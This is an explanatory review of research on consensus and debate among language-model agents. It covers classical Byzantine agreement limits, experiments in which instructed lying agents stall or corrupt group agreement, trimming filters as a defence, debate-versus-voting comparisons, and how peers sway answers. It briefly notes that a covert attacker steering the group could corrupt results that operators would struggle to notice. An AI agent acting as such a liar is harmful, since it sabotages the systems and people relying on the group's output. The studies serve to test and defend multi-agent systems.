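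| Agent 2 hears from the lead, agent 1 and agent 3 | 20, 20, 30 | 20, 20, 30 |
| Agent 3 hears from the lead, agent 1 and agent 2 | (liar) | 30, 20, 20 |
| Honest agents adopt | 20 | 20 |

Agent 1 can now reach agreement with the other honest agents even though it still can't tell who is lying. If a lying lead sends each of the three honest agents a different number, they all end up with the same three numbers and can use a default they fixed beforehand. For a joint decision, each agent takes a turn as lead and sends its own number. All honest agents then hold the same list and can apply the same rule, such as taking the median.

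The limit for larger groups follows from the case of three. If six agents could cope with two liars, three agents could cope with one by each simulating two of the six, because the liar would control only two of the simulated agents. Three agents can't cope with one liar, so six can't cope with two. The limit holds only if liars can misreport what others said. Lamport and colleagues show that if every message carries a signature nobody can forge, the honest agents can agree however many liars there are.

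### Agreeing on a number

The bound determines when a suitable algorithm exists, but agents with only a plain-language prompt may not behave as that algorithm would. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this with a game in *Can AI Agents Agree?* Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents propose a number with a short public justification, read the other proposals and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it.

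When every agent is honest, a simple program could win by the second round, because all agents see the same proposals and could all adopt the lowest. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 such games. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its games, and the 8-billion model in 15.8 per cent. Success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of 4 to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. Mentioning that there might be Byzantine agents, when there were none, lowered the larger model's success from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent and doubled the time it took to converge.

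Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, a group in which the classical bound allows at most three. The Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't tell different agents different things, which is how one traitor defeats a group of three. Even so, adding just one made the success rate collapse. Nearly all the failed games ran out of time, and groups seldom stopped on an invalid result.

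Two features of the game made this kind of failure more likely. Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement, but not to steer the group towards a particular number. Their votes also counted under the stopping rule. With three Byzantine agents in a group of eleven, stopping required eight votes, so if all three voted to continue, every honest agent had to vote to stop. Some groups that ran out of time may therefore have already agreed on a number. An attacker trying to steer the group towards a particular number might have caused fewer stalls and more corrupted results, which are harder for an operator to notice.

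### Discarding the extremes

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested the bound more directly and tried a classical remedy. Fifteen honest agents, built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, played a similar game in which agents exchanged numbers but no justifications. The group succeeded if all honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds. With 15 honest agents, theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists for up to seven liars, because the group then has 22 agents, which meets the required minimum of 3 × 7 + 1.

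The remedy is a filter that removes the $B$ lowest and $B$ highest numbers an agent receives before the rest are passed to the model. If $B = 2$, five honest agents propose 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26, and two liars propose 1 and 49, the filter leaves 22, 23 and 25. It also removes two honest proposals, but every remaining number lies within the honest range. The table gives success rates over ten games at three temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words.

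| Temperature | No liars | Two liars | Two liars, filter | Four liars | Four liars, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten games are too few to rely on any individual figure, but the filter's advantage is clear. Without the filter, extra rounds didn't help. With six liars, which is still within the bound, no unfiltered group agreed in 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

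The filter also helped groups with no liars. When Anand and Pappas removed six numbers from each end in these groups, success rose from 60 to 100 per cent, perhaps because the models had a narrower range to choose from. The filter also kept working with more than seven liars. This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that some adversary could defeat it. The liars in this game pushed towards 0 or 50, where the filter removes their numbers, but a liar who stayed within the honest range might get through. The experiment didn't test validity, because any shared number counted as success, whoever had proposed it.

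The filter added little in a network where each agent heard only some of the others. Agents without the filter already did well there with up to four liars, the limit for that network.

### A stronger model in a divided network

Both studies used small models, and a larger one can do much better. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents chose between red and blue for up to 50 rounds. If all chose the same colour, agents that preferred it earned 20 pence each and any others earned 15 pence. Otherwise, they earned nothing. Six open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6-sol, tested under a narrower set of conditions, did so in 129 of 180.

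Model size alone doesn't explain why some groups agree more often than others. When agents could message the whole network, groups using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters agreed in all 30 games, while groups using one with 72 billion agreed in none. Jones and colleagues found that groups agreed more often when their agents rarely held out against a majority of their neighbours, and agents using ChatGPT 5.6-sol held out least.

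Following the majority has led hundreds of agents to agree on the same arbitrary option in other experiments, but it works poorly in a network of small cliques. When the 36 agents formed nine tightly linked groups of four, ChatGPT 5.6-sol never reached consensus without messages, but did so in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could write to each other. Agents in an all-red clique have little reason to switch, even if the neighbouring clique is all blue. The colours then stop changing before the network agrees, so a system that waited for stable answers would stop without consensus. Messages helped because agents used them to tell neighbours about parts of the network those neighbours couldn't see, such as a larger blue cluster.

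### Coordination without judgement

No option in these games is better than another, whether agents are choosing a number from 0 to 50 or choosing between red and blue. An agent can adopt another's number without giving up anything it has reason to believe, and the only good argument for a number is that others are likely to choose it. The games therefore test whether agents can coordinate, and following the majority is a good way to do so. In a debate with a right answer, following the majority can lead a minority that is correct to give up its answer, leaving the whole group in agreement on a wrong one.

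Agents that answer factual questions reach agreement much more easily. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, all three agents gave the same answer after the last round on 4,020 of 4,158 questions, but that answer was wrong on 586 of them. Of the 1,963 questions on which the agents first disagreed, 23.9 per cent ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used language models to label problems in 3,211 failed debates and a sample of 500 successful ones. They found premature consensus in 71 per cent of the failed debates and 20 per cent of the successful ones. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents look up documents reduced failures from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that require several facts. Looking up documents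 could not help in the number game, because there is no fact to find.

A group can meet the classical conditions of agreement, validity and termination and still adopt a wrong answer, because an agent that sincerely argues for one isn't Byzantine. The trimming filter is also hard to apply to written answers, because they have no highest or lowest value to remove, and a liar may argue persuasively for a false answer instead of proposing an extreme one. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the classical approach by having each receiver estimate its own confidence in a peer's response, since a Byzantine agent could claim to be certain. This keeps the sender from inflating its score, but a receiver that shares the sender's mistake may still rate the response highly.

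## Does exchanging reasons give better answers than voting?

In one of the first tests of debate, Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debating agents solved 85 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77 per cent for a single agent. But Condorcet's theorem shows that extra agents can improve accuracy without exchanging reasons, so debate should be compared with a majority vote over the agents' first answers to see whether the exchange itself helps.

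Du and colleagues reported a gain over voting too, but a debate takes many more responses than a vote. Three agents that answer once and revise twice write nine responses, while a vote needs only the first three. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave both methods the same number of responses on school mathematics problems, and debate did no better than voting.

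The program that extracts the answers can also affect which method scores higher. Choi and colleagues first scored Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with the extraction rule that Du and colleagues had used. Debate got 75.3 per cent of the school mathematics problems right and voting got 67.0 per cent. When they told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 per cent and voting 94.0 per cent. The older rule had marked some right answers as wrong because it missed them in the text. Perhaps revising made the answers easier to extract, which would have raised debate's score under that rule even if the reasoning was no better.

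### Five agents on seven tests

Choi and colleagues ran the comparison on seven tests, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Five copies of one model debated for two, three or five rounds. Either every copy read all the others, each read only some of the others, or a central agent did the updating. The table shows average scores across the seven tests.

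| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate scored higher than a single agent but lower than voting. Longer debates did worse. When all the Qwen agents read one another's responses, the average score fell from 73.8 per cent after two rounds to 70.5 after five. With a central agent, Qwen scored at most 66.7 per cent, less than one agent working alone.

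Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from one test of 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99 per cent and the best version of debate 76. Voting probably works so well there because agents that miscalculate rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Without arithmetic, the same debate averages 73.4 per cent and voting 73.2. For Llama, voting still leads without arithmetic, by 69.7 to 67.4 per cent. The results are therefore good evidence that debate added nothing to the vote, and weaker evidence that it generally does harm.

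A larger Qwen model and a group of three GPT-4 agents gave similar results. On four tests, GPT-4's accuracy after one round of debate was within a point of its accuracy with a vote. The clearest exception was when the small Qwen agents were given different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and scored 84.2 per cent on medical questions with debate and 82.4 with a vote.

### Why reading other answers may leave beliefs unchanged

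Choi and colleagues explain the results with a simple model of how an agent responds to its peers' answers. The agent's belief consists of a weight on each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. When it reads a set of responses, including its own, it adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

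Let $S$ be the agent's total weight and $p$ the share on the right answer, so that the right answer has weight $Sp$. The agent now reads $n$ responses. If the agents that wrote them also give the right answer with probability $p$ on average, about $np$ of the responses will be right. The agent's expected new belief in the right answer is

$$\frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p$$

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where the gambler may win or lose a great deal but on average breaks even. Likewise, a debate may move agents towards the truth or away from it, but on average it does neither.

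In an example with three agents, each has weights of 3 and 2 and reads the others' first answers. Before the exchange, each agent is right with probability 0.6, and their majority is right with probability 0.648. The number of right first answers determines what happens next.

| Right first answers | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer | Chance that the new majority is right |
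|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Weighted average | | 0.600 | 0.642 |

Each agent is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the majority is now slightly less reliable. All three agents have read the same answers, so their beliefs are now correlated and the majority corrects fewer individual mistakes. If the weights were 2 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, the exchange would raise the majority's accuracy slightly, from 0.352 to 0.358.

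### How well the model fits real debates

Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents from round to round. For Qwen, it hardly changed on medicine and common sense, as predicted, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4 per cent in round 1 to 40.5 per cent in round 5.

The martingale model fits the arithmetic results less well. Single Qwen agents got 81.4 per cent right, but the average in round 1 of the debate was 54.0 per cent, and it stayed near 50 after that. If round 1 is the first revision, as the numbering suggests, agents lost an average of 27 points in the first exchange, which is too large a loss for a martingale to explain.

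The model's main simplification is that it counts messages only as votes. In the exchange about Brazil's former capital, agent A's date and agent B's remark about fame would each add 1 to the weight of Rio. An agent that can tell a good argument from a bad one should give the good one more weight. If right answers tend to come with better arguments, messages supporting them would then tend to add more weight than messages supporting wrong answers.

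Choi and colleagues estimated a ceiling on the gain from discussion by using a program that had the right answers and stopped any agent that gave one from changing it. After five rounds among Qwen agents that all read one another's responses, the average score was 82.9 per cent, compared with 76.9 for the vote. Real systems don't have the right answers, so the researchers also tried using the majority as a substitute. In one version, an agent kept its answer if the previous round's majority had agreed with it. In another, it copied the majority 30 per cent of the time. Both raised the two-round score from 73.3 to about 76.3 per cent, still slightly below the vote's score.

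The derivation also assumes that the agents are alike. If one agent is better than its peers, exchanging messages lowers its expected belief in the right answer and raises theirs. But if all agents read one another and start with the same total weight, the group's average belief still doesn't change. Mixing models therefore avoids this result only if the better agent's messages also carry more weight.

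Right and wrong answers may not pull equally in practice. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out what happens if a wrong agent corrects its answer with probability $c$ in each round and a right agent corrupts its answer with probability $k$. The change in average accuracy is

$$(1-p)c - pk$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below $c/(c+k)$. Suppose wrong agents switch to the right answer 30 per cent of the time and right agents switch away from it 10 per cent of the time. Debate then raises accuracy from 60 to 66 per cent on hard questions and lowers it from 90 to 84 per cent on easy ones, because there are so many more right answers to lose. The formula treats both rates as fixed, however many peers are right, which is a rough approximation at best.

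Some models do better in debate than the martingale predicts. *When Debate Helps* (2026) treats the martingale as a null hypothesis, the result expected if agents merely mix the answers they see. Under the same protocol, the small model Qwen3-4B showed a persistent gain over voting.

### Giving right answers more influence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, a reply to Choi and colleagues, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accepted their model but changed the protocol. They had agents attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer, and proved that expected belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

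The three-agent case shows why. Suppose a right answer still adds 1 to its weight, but a wrong answer adds only 0.5 because it is stated with less confidence. After one round, each agent's expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.644, and the majority is right with probability 0.705 instead of 0.642.

This depends on confidence scores that indicate whether an answer is right, and Du and colleagues had found that agents can be highly confident on both sides of a disagreement. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their models with rewards for reporting high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, and for reaching the right answer after reading others' scores.

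They also changed how a debate begins, by sampling ten answers and choosing five that include as many different ones as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79 to 91 per cent. But this selection discards repeated answers, and voting relies on repetition to find the right one. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the right answer may hold only two of the five places. The proof that the selection helps assumes that debates with more distinct answers succeed at least as often as those with fewer. In ordinary debates, Zhu and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between the diversity of first answers and the gain from debating, 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

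With both changes, debate beat the vote by an average of about 2.4 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama across the eight reported scores, whereas ordinary debate had lost to the vote with both models. But the improved debates used extra samples and specially trained models, so these results don't show that exchanging reasons is a better use of the same resources.

In another reply, *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from different assumptions and proves that debate is more accurate than a vote over the first answers. It assumes that each response reflects some underlying interpretation of the task, and that agents use Bayes's rule to infer which interpretation is correct. A response that is much more probable under the correct interpretation can then outweigh several that are only slightly more probable under a wrong one.

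The proof requires that at least one agent start with reasoning that fits the correct interpretation best, and that the responses in each round be independent once the interpretation is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. Copying is hard to rule out after the first exchange, and agents that overlook it are prone to persuasion bias.

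Their experiments support this. Groups of seven agents debated for up to ten rounds on six tests, most of which involved judging answers written by others. Across the 22 combinations of model and test, debate beat voting in 15, lost in 6 and tied in 1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained four points on LLMBar, a test of whether a response follows its instructions, while Llama 3.1-8B lost almost eight on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks. Many of the differences were smaller than the margin of error.

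*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind Hu and colleagues' theorem and Choi and colleagues' martingale result, which makes clear that the two don't contradict each other. Choi and colleagues assume that a message adds one vote for its answer, while Hu and colleagues assume that it is evidence whose strength depends on its content and that the reader judges that strength correctly.

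### Debate and voting on the same budget

A fair vote should have as much computation as the debate, and reading peers adds a lot to a debate's bill. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens. Let $K$ agents write $T$ responses each, including the first, and let $r$ be the response's share of the tokens in one question and answer. If agents read only their peers' latest responses, the debate costs as much as

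$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers. When questions and responses are equally long, $r$ is one half. Three agents that revise once then use as many tokens as 9 separate answers, and five agents that revise twice use as many as 35. Choi and colleagues' vote matched or beat such debates with just five.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, nevertheless found that debate did slightly better than voting. They tested Llama 3.1-70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, using up to about 20 times the compute needed for one answer. A single answer was right 64.3 per cent of the time, a vote among ten answers 68.7 per cent, and a debate among four agents 70.0 per cent. Mixture-of-agents did best, at 71.4 per cent. In this design, several models write answers, the next layer of models combines them into new ones, and a last model produces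 the final answer.

Debate answered 13 more questions per 1,000 correctly than voting did. The standard error of a score near 70 per cent on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so chance could plausibly explain the lead. Each score is also the best of several settings, and debate had more settings to choose from because both the agents and the rounds can vary.

Other comparisons on similar budgets found no advantage:

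- Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also used MMLU-Pro, with another open model and an equal number of tokens, and debate came out 1.5 points below voting.
- *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three rounds of debate among three agents with a vote over nine separate answers, using 23 small models. Debate beat a single agent, but its advantage disappeared against the nine answers.
- *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested debate and two other ways of organising agents on six tests in which every agent saw the whole question. None of them beat a vote with the same computation.

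Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer from one agent. In 53 of these, the gain disappeared once the single agent could answer several times. So when every agent can see the full question, debate rarely does much better than a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

### Debates that lower accuracy

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested whether mixing stronger and weaker models helps. They formed ten three-agent groups from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the weakest model. They then compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

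Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. It fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions but rose in six of the ten on school mathematics. Some changes were within the margin of error, but the largest were not. The accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The group's initial vote was already less accurate than Llama alone.

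A majority of strong agents didn't guarantee a gain either. A group of two GPT agents and one Mistral agent lost 0.4 to 2.2 points on each test. Three Llama agents debating one another also lost points on all three tests, so weak partners don't explain every loss. But the group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on mathematics.

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) suggest why debate among similar models fails. When most agents begin with the same answer, the others tend to adopt it whether or not it is right, and similar agents soon stop changing their answers. If the models share a misconception, they all settle on the same mistake. Estornell and Liu's theory also implies that agents with different abilities should debate better, but Wynn and colleagues regard their own results as evidence that such agents often don't in practice.

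### When one right agent could be enough

Debate has more to offer when a right answer is easy to recognise once someone has explained it. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied this in human groups and called the property demonstrability. He and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986:

- The group shares a system for judging solutions, such as the rules of arithmetic.
- There is enough information to solve the problem.
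- Members who are wrong know enough to recognise a right solution when they see one.
- A member who is right has the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

On mathematical problems that meet these conditions, a single member with the right answer usually convinces the group, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". When the answer is harder to demonstrate, that member needs the support of at least one other. On matters of taste or judgement, there may be nothing to demonstrate, and the majority tends to prevail.

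The difference is large when most members start out wrong. Suppose each of five members is independently right 40 per cent of the time. At least one is right in 92.2 per cent of cases, at least two in 66.3 per cent, and a majority in only 31.7 per cent. If one correct member could always persuade the others, the group would be right almost three times as often as by majority vote.

Groups of agents reach this ideal only part of the time. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned a wrong initial majority in 63.7 per cent of cases, and teams of identical models did so in 42.9 per cent. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But *Recursive Collective Intelligence* found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, confident agents outvoted the one agent that was right. On the tests where every agent saw the whole question, the only method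 that beat voting was to have a reviewer pick one of the members' answers.

On a multiple-choice test, the share of questions that at least one agent gets right exaggerates what debate could achieve. If five agents guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 76 per cent of the time, but it will have no argument to show the others. Even a sound argument helps only if the other agents can follow it, which is Laughlin's third condition. This may be the condition that small models fail, and most of the experiments above used small models. Stronger models might check a peer's argument more reliably, in which case these results would understate what debate can do today.

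Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams in which one agent was better placed to answer than the rest. The teams did worse than their expert working alone, even when the researchers told them who the expert was, so the difficulty was in using expertise rather than finding it. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. If an expert correctly estimates a quantity at 100 and two others say 40, a plain average gives 60, which is 40 too low. But compromise also limited the damage an agent could do by deliberately misleading the team.

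### When no agent has all the evidence

In most of these experiments, every agent receives the same question and no other evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between such agents can't add information about the answer, because everything in them comes from the shared question and chance. Debate may still help by giving a model more time to work on the information it already has, but separate attempts do that too.

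Exchanging reasons can give a better answer than voting when each agent holds a different part of the evidence. Suppose three people are choosing between candidates A and B. A has six strengths and B has three. Everyone knows all of B's strengths, but each person knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each sees three strengths for B and two for A, so they all vote for B. If they pooled their information, they would choose A.

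Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985 with groups of four students who chose among three fictional candidates for student president. When every student received all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each student saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did, although each group still had all the information between them. The students mostly discussed facts they all already knew and facts that supported the candidate they had favoured beforehand.

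Agents cannot reliably solve a hidden profile by voting on their first answers, however the votes are counted, because voting does not share the facts that would change their votes. Exchanging reasons can solve it, but only if agents mention what they alone know and the others draw the right conclusion from it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open model on such problems, with the evidence split between the agents. Debate did better than a vote, though the vote had a smaller budget. But it did worse than picking one of the four options at random, which isn't surprising when each agent's evidence points to a wrong answer. It also did worse than a control in which agents read messages with mismatched content, which suggests that the gain over the vote didn't come from pooling the evidence.

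Agents did better when the task was to find the evidence. In the DocSweep test, the answer depends on facts scattered through more documents than any one agent can read. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* reports that agents left to organise themselves often opened the same documents, but still beat the vote. Groups that divided up the reading did better still. They found the answer more often than an equal number of separate attempts did, even when one correct attempt was enough to count as success, which is the best result any vote over those attempts could achieve.

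## When an agent changes its answer, what changed it?

A group's accuracy score reflects only the net effect of the answers a debate corrected and the answers it spoiled. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted the two separately in debates among three copies of one model. Their results suggest that the number of changed answers is a poor guide to whether a debate helped. Agents built on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and on Llama 3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but when the first majority was right, the Llama groups ended on a wrong answer 8.5 per cent of the time and the Sonnet groups only 2.2 per cent.

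A transcript is also not enough to determine why an agent changed its answer, as agent C's switch to Rio showed. That requires knowing what the agent would have written if it had read something else.

### Asking again without the peers

Experimenters can test whether peers' messages change an agent's answer by running the later rounds again without those messages. In this reflection baseline, each agent receives the question, its own previous answer and the same request to revise, for as many rounds as the debate lasts. If agents change their answers more often in the debate than in the baseline, the extra changes come from the peers' messages and not from the extra attempts.

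The baseline is necessary because models change many answers that nobody has contradicted, though how many depends on the questions, the wording and the model. Hao and colleagues' figure of 37 per cent for GPT-4o covers only questions on which its copies had disagreed, which are the ones it is least sure of. On all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when they asked it to answer again and 16.7 per cent when they asked it to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model had disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 per cent of its answers on reflection and Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 per cent. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers, 47.8 per cent, when it could see what its peers had chosen, but without a baseline an observer would have attributed those changes to the peers.

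Asking a model to reconsider can itself influence its answer. *Certainty robustness* (2026) examines the question "Are you sure?", which contains no new evidence but suggests that something may be wrong. A model that then drops a right answer is either unstable or too deferential to that suggestion. Because reflection can include some social influence, the baseline should use the same wording as the debate.

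Debate also makes the prompt much longer, and a long prompt may change an agent's answer whatever it contains. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) therefore added another control, in which agents revised their answers after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. If agents change their answers as often in this control as in the debate, the relevance of their peers' arguments can't explain the changes. They warn that the unrelated reasoning isn't pure noise, since an agent may pick up a useful method of calculation from it.

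### Sorting the changes

Hao and colleagues used the baseline to sort changes by what it took to produce them. Their five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed on 1,040 questions, giving 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. For each pair, they made the three runs suggested earlier for agent C: alone, with the peers' bare answers, and with the peers' full reasoning. If the answer changed when the agent was alone, they put the change in the first row of the table, whatever happened in the other runs. If the answer stayed the same in that run but switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw the bare answers, they called the change strict conformity. If it switched to a peer's answer only in the run with reasoning, they attributed the change to the reasoning.

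| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Share | Corrections | Corruptions | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 1,923 | 37.0% | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Peers' bare answers | 960 | 18.5% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning | 487 | 9.4% | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% | | | |
| No change in any run | 1,687 | 32.4% | | | |

In the run with bare answers, agents changed 2,436 answers. More than half of those agents also changed their answers when alone, so counting every change as conformity would give two and a half times as many cases as the stricter definition allows.

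The sorting is only approximate, since each agent had a single run of each kind. An agent that ignored its peers and picked one of two answers by coin toss every time would, a quarter of the time, keep its answer when alone and change it in the run with peers. It would then count as conforming if a peer had given the other answer. Some of the 960 cases are probably like this. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent that happened to change its answer when alone goes into the first row even if its peers would have changed it anyway.

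Corrections outnumbered corruptions among the changes that needed only a request to reconsider or a list of answers. Corruptions slightly outnumbered corrections among the changes that required reasoning, but the difference is small enough to be chance. These counts depend heavily on the peers' answers. Of the agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it when alone, 49.2 per cent had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3 per cent faced a majority that was right.

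Hao and colleagues tested how the makeup of a peer group affects an agent's answer. They took 250 cases in which an agent had started with a wrong answer, and showed it only the answers of four invented peers. The agent ended up right in 5.6 per cent of cases when none of the peers was right, 14.0 per cent when one was, 61.2 per cent when two were and 89.2 per cent when three were. An agent's readiness to follow its peers can therefore correct it or mislead it, depending on how many of them are right.

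It is hard to make agents resist wrong answers from their peers without also making them resist right ones. Hao and colleagues trained a program to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, then instructed the most susceptible fifth to think independently. In this group, switches from a right answer to a wrong one fell by 1.4 percentage points and switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

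### When debate and reflection lead to different results

In this experiment, individual agents were right more often after reading their peers' full reasoning than after reflecting alone, by 45.9 to 42.2 per cent on the disputed questions. The majority vote was no more accurate, at 77.35 per cent over all 4,900 questions in the sample in both conditions. Debate produced a right majority on 107 questions that reflection got wrong, and the reverse happened on another 107. Debate also used 57 per cent more tokens.

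Debate also had no advantage with small models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests. They gave hard arithmetic and science problems to groups of ten agents built on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Debate was either as accurate as reflection or less accurate, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

Li and colleagues found the opposite with models that reason at length before they answer. In a follow-up where debate and private reflection started from the same first answers, agents that debated ended with more right answers than agents that revised privately. In the main set of 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, always keeping the first majority answer would have prevented 251 right majorities from turning wrong, but it would also have prevented 804 corrections. The main set alone can't show whether peers caused those corrections, since private reflection might have produced some of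 them too. The follow-up is better evidence that, for some models, peers contribute something an extra attempt does not.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues used the same baseline to look for the moment when a change becomes settled. They built a test, MAD Bench, of 2,400 questions in three equal parts: knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety, where a model may have to decide whether to refuse a request. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, so a change can count as a correction or a corruption. The other 700 have none, so a change can show that an agent was influenced but not that it made an error. One example is whether a school should stream pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the top and bottom groups.

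Batra and colleagues had three copies of one model answer each question and then revise their answers for three rounds, once in a debate and once in the reflection baseline. They tested three models whose weights anyone can download and inspect: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B.

Batra and colleagues interrupted each agent after it had read its peers' messages but before it wrote any reasoning. They added the start of the final-answer line to its context, so that it had to produce an option's letter next, and recorded which letter it gave the highest probability. They then compared this forced answer with the one the agent gave after writing out its reasoning. In the exchange about Brazil's former capital, agent C would have had to name a city immediately after reading A's and B's messages.

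The table covers only cases where an agent changed its answer, and gives the share in which the forced answer already matched the new one.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the changes in debate, then, the agent already gave the new answer when forced to answer before writing any reasoning. It was already leaning towards that answer, though the reasoning that followed may look like how it got there. When agents kept their answers, the forced answer matched in 97 to 99 per cent of cases in both conditions, so the method doesn't simply detect early decisions more easily in debates.

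Batra and colleagues ran two checks on Qwen. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap between debate and reflection roughly unchanged, so the gap doesn't depend on how much text comes before the answer. When they inserted reasoning about another question instead, the gap shrank from 43.0 to 4.6 points. They conclude that text which merely looks like reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But about two thirds of the narrowing came from a rise in the reflection figure, from 22.3 to 48.0 per cent. That rise is hard to explain, so this check is less clear than the one with filler.

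An early answer can still be a considered one, because a model processes its peers' arguments as it reads them and may recognise a good one before it writes anything. In a debate, the new answer is also often already in a peer's message, whereas an agent that reflects alone may have to work it out from scratch. Some gap between debate and reflection would therefore appear even among agents that judged their peers' arguments well. The experiment shows that the change happens during reading, but not whether the agent responded to the argument or to the fact that a peer had made it.

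### Bare answers and reasons

To separate the effect of a peer's final answer from that of the rest of its message, Batra and colleagues edited the messages an agent saw when at least one peer disagreed with it. One version kept only the line with each peer's final answer, and another removed only that line. For each version, they measured the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own previous answer, and compared them with the odds when the agent saw no peer messages.

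On Qwen, the bare answer multiplied the odds by about 1.8 and the reasoning by about 3.7. Together they multiplied them by 7. Because the effects multiply, Batra and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where they add up. The shifts are 0.59 for the answer and 1.31 for the reasoning, so the reasoning accounts for

$$\frac{1.31}{0.59 + 1.31} \approx 69\%$$

of the influence. On Gemma the share was 60 per cent. The split is less exact for Gemma and Llama, because the two parts didn't add up to the effect of the whole message.

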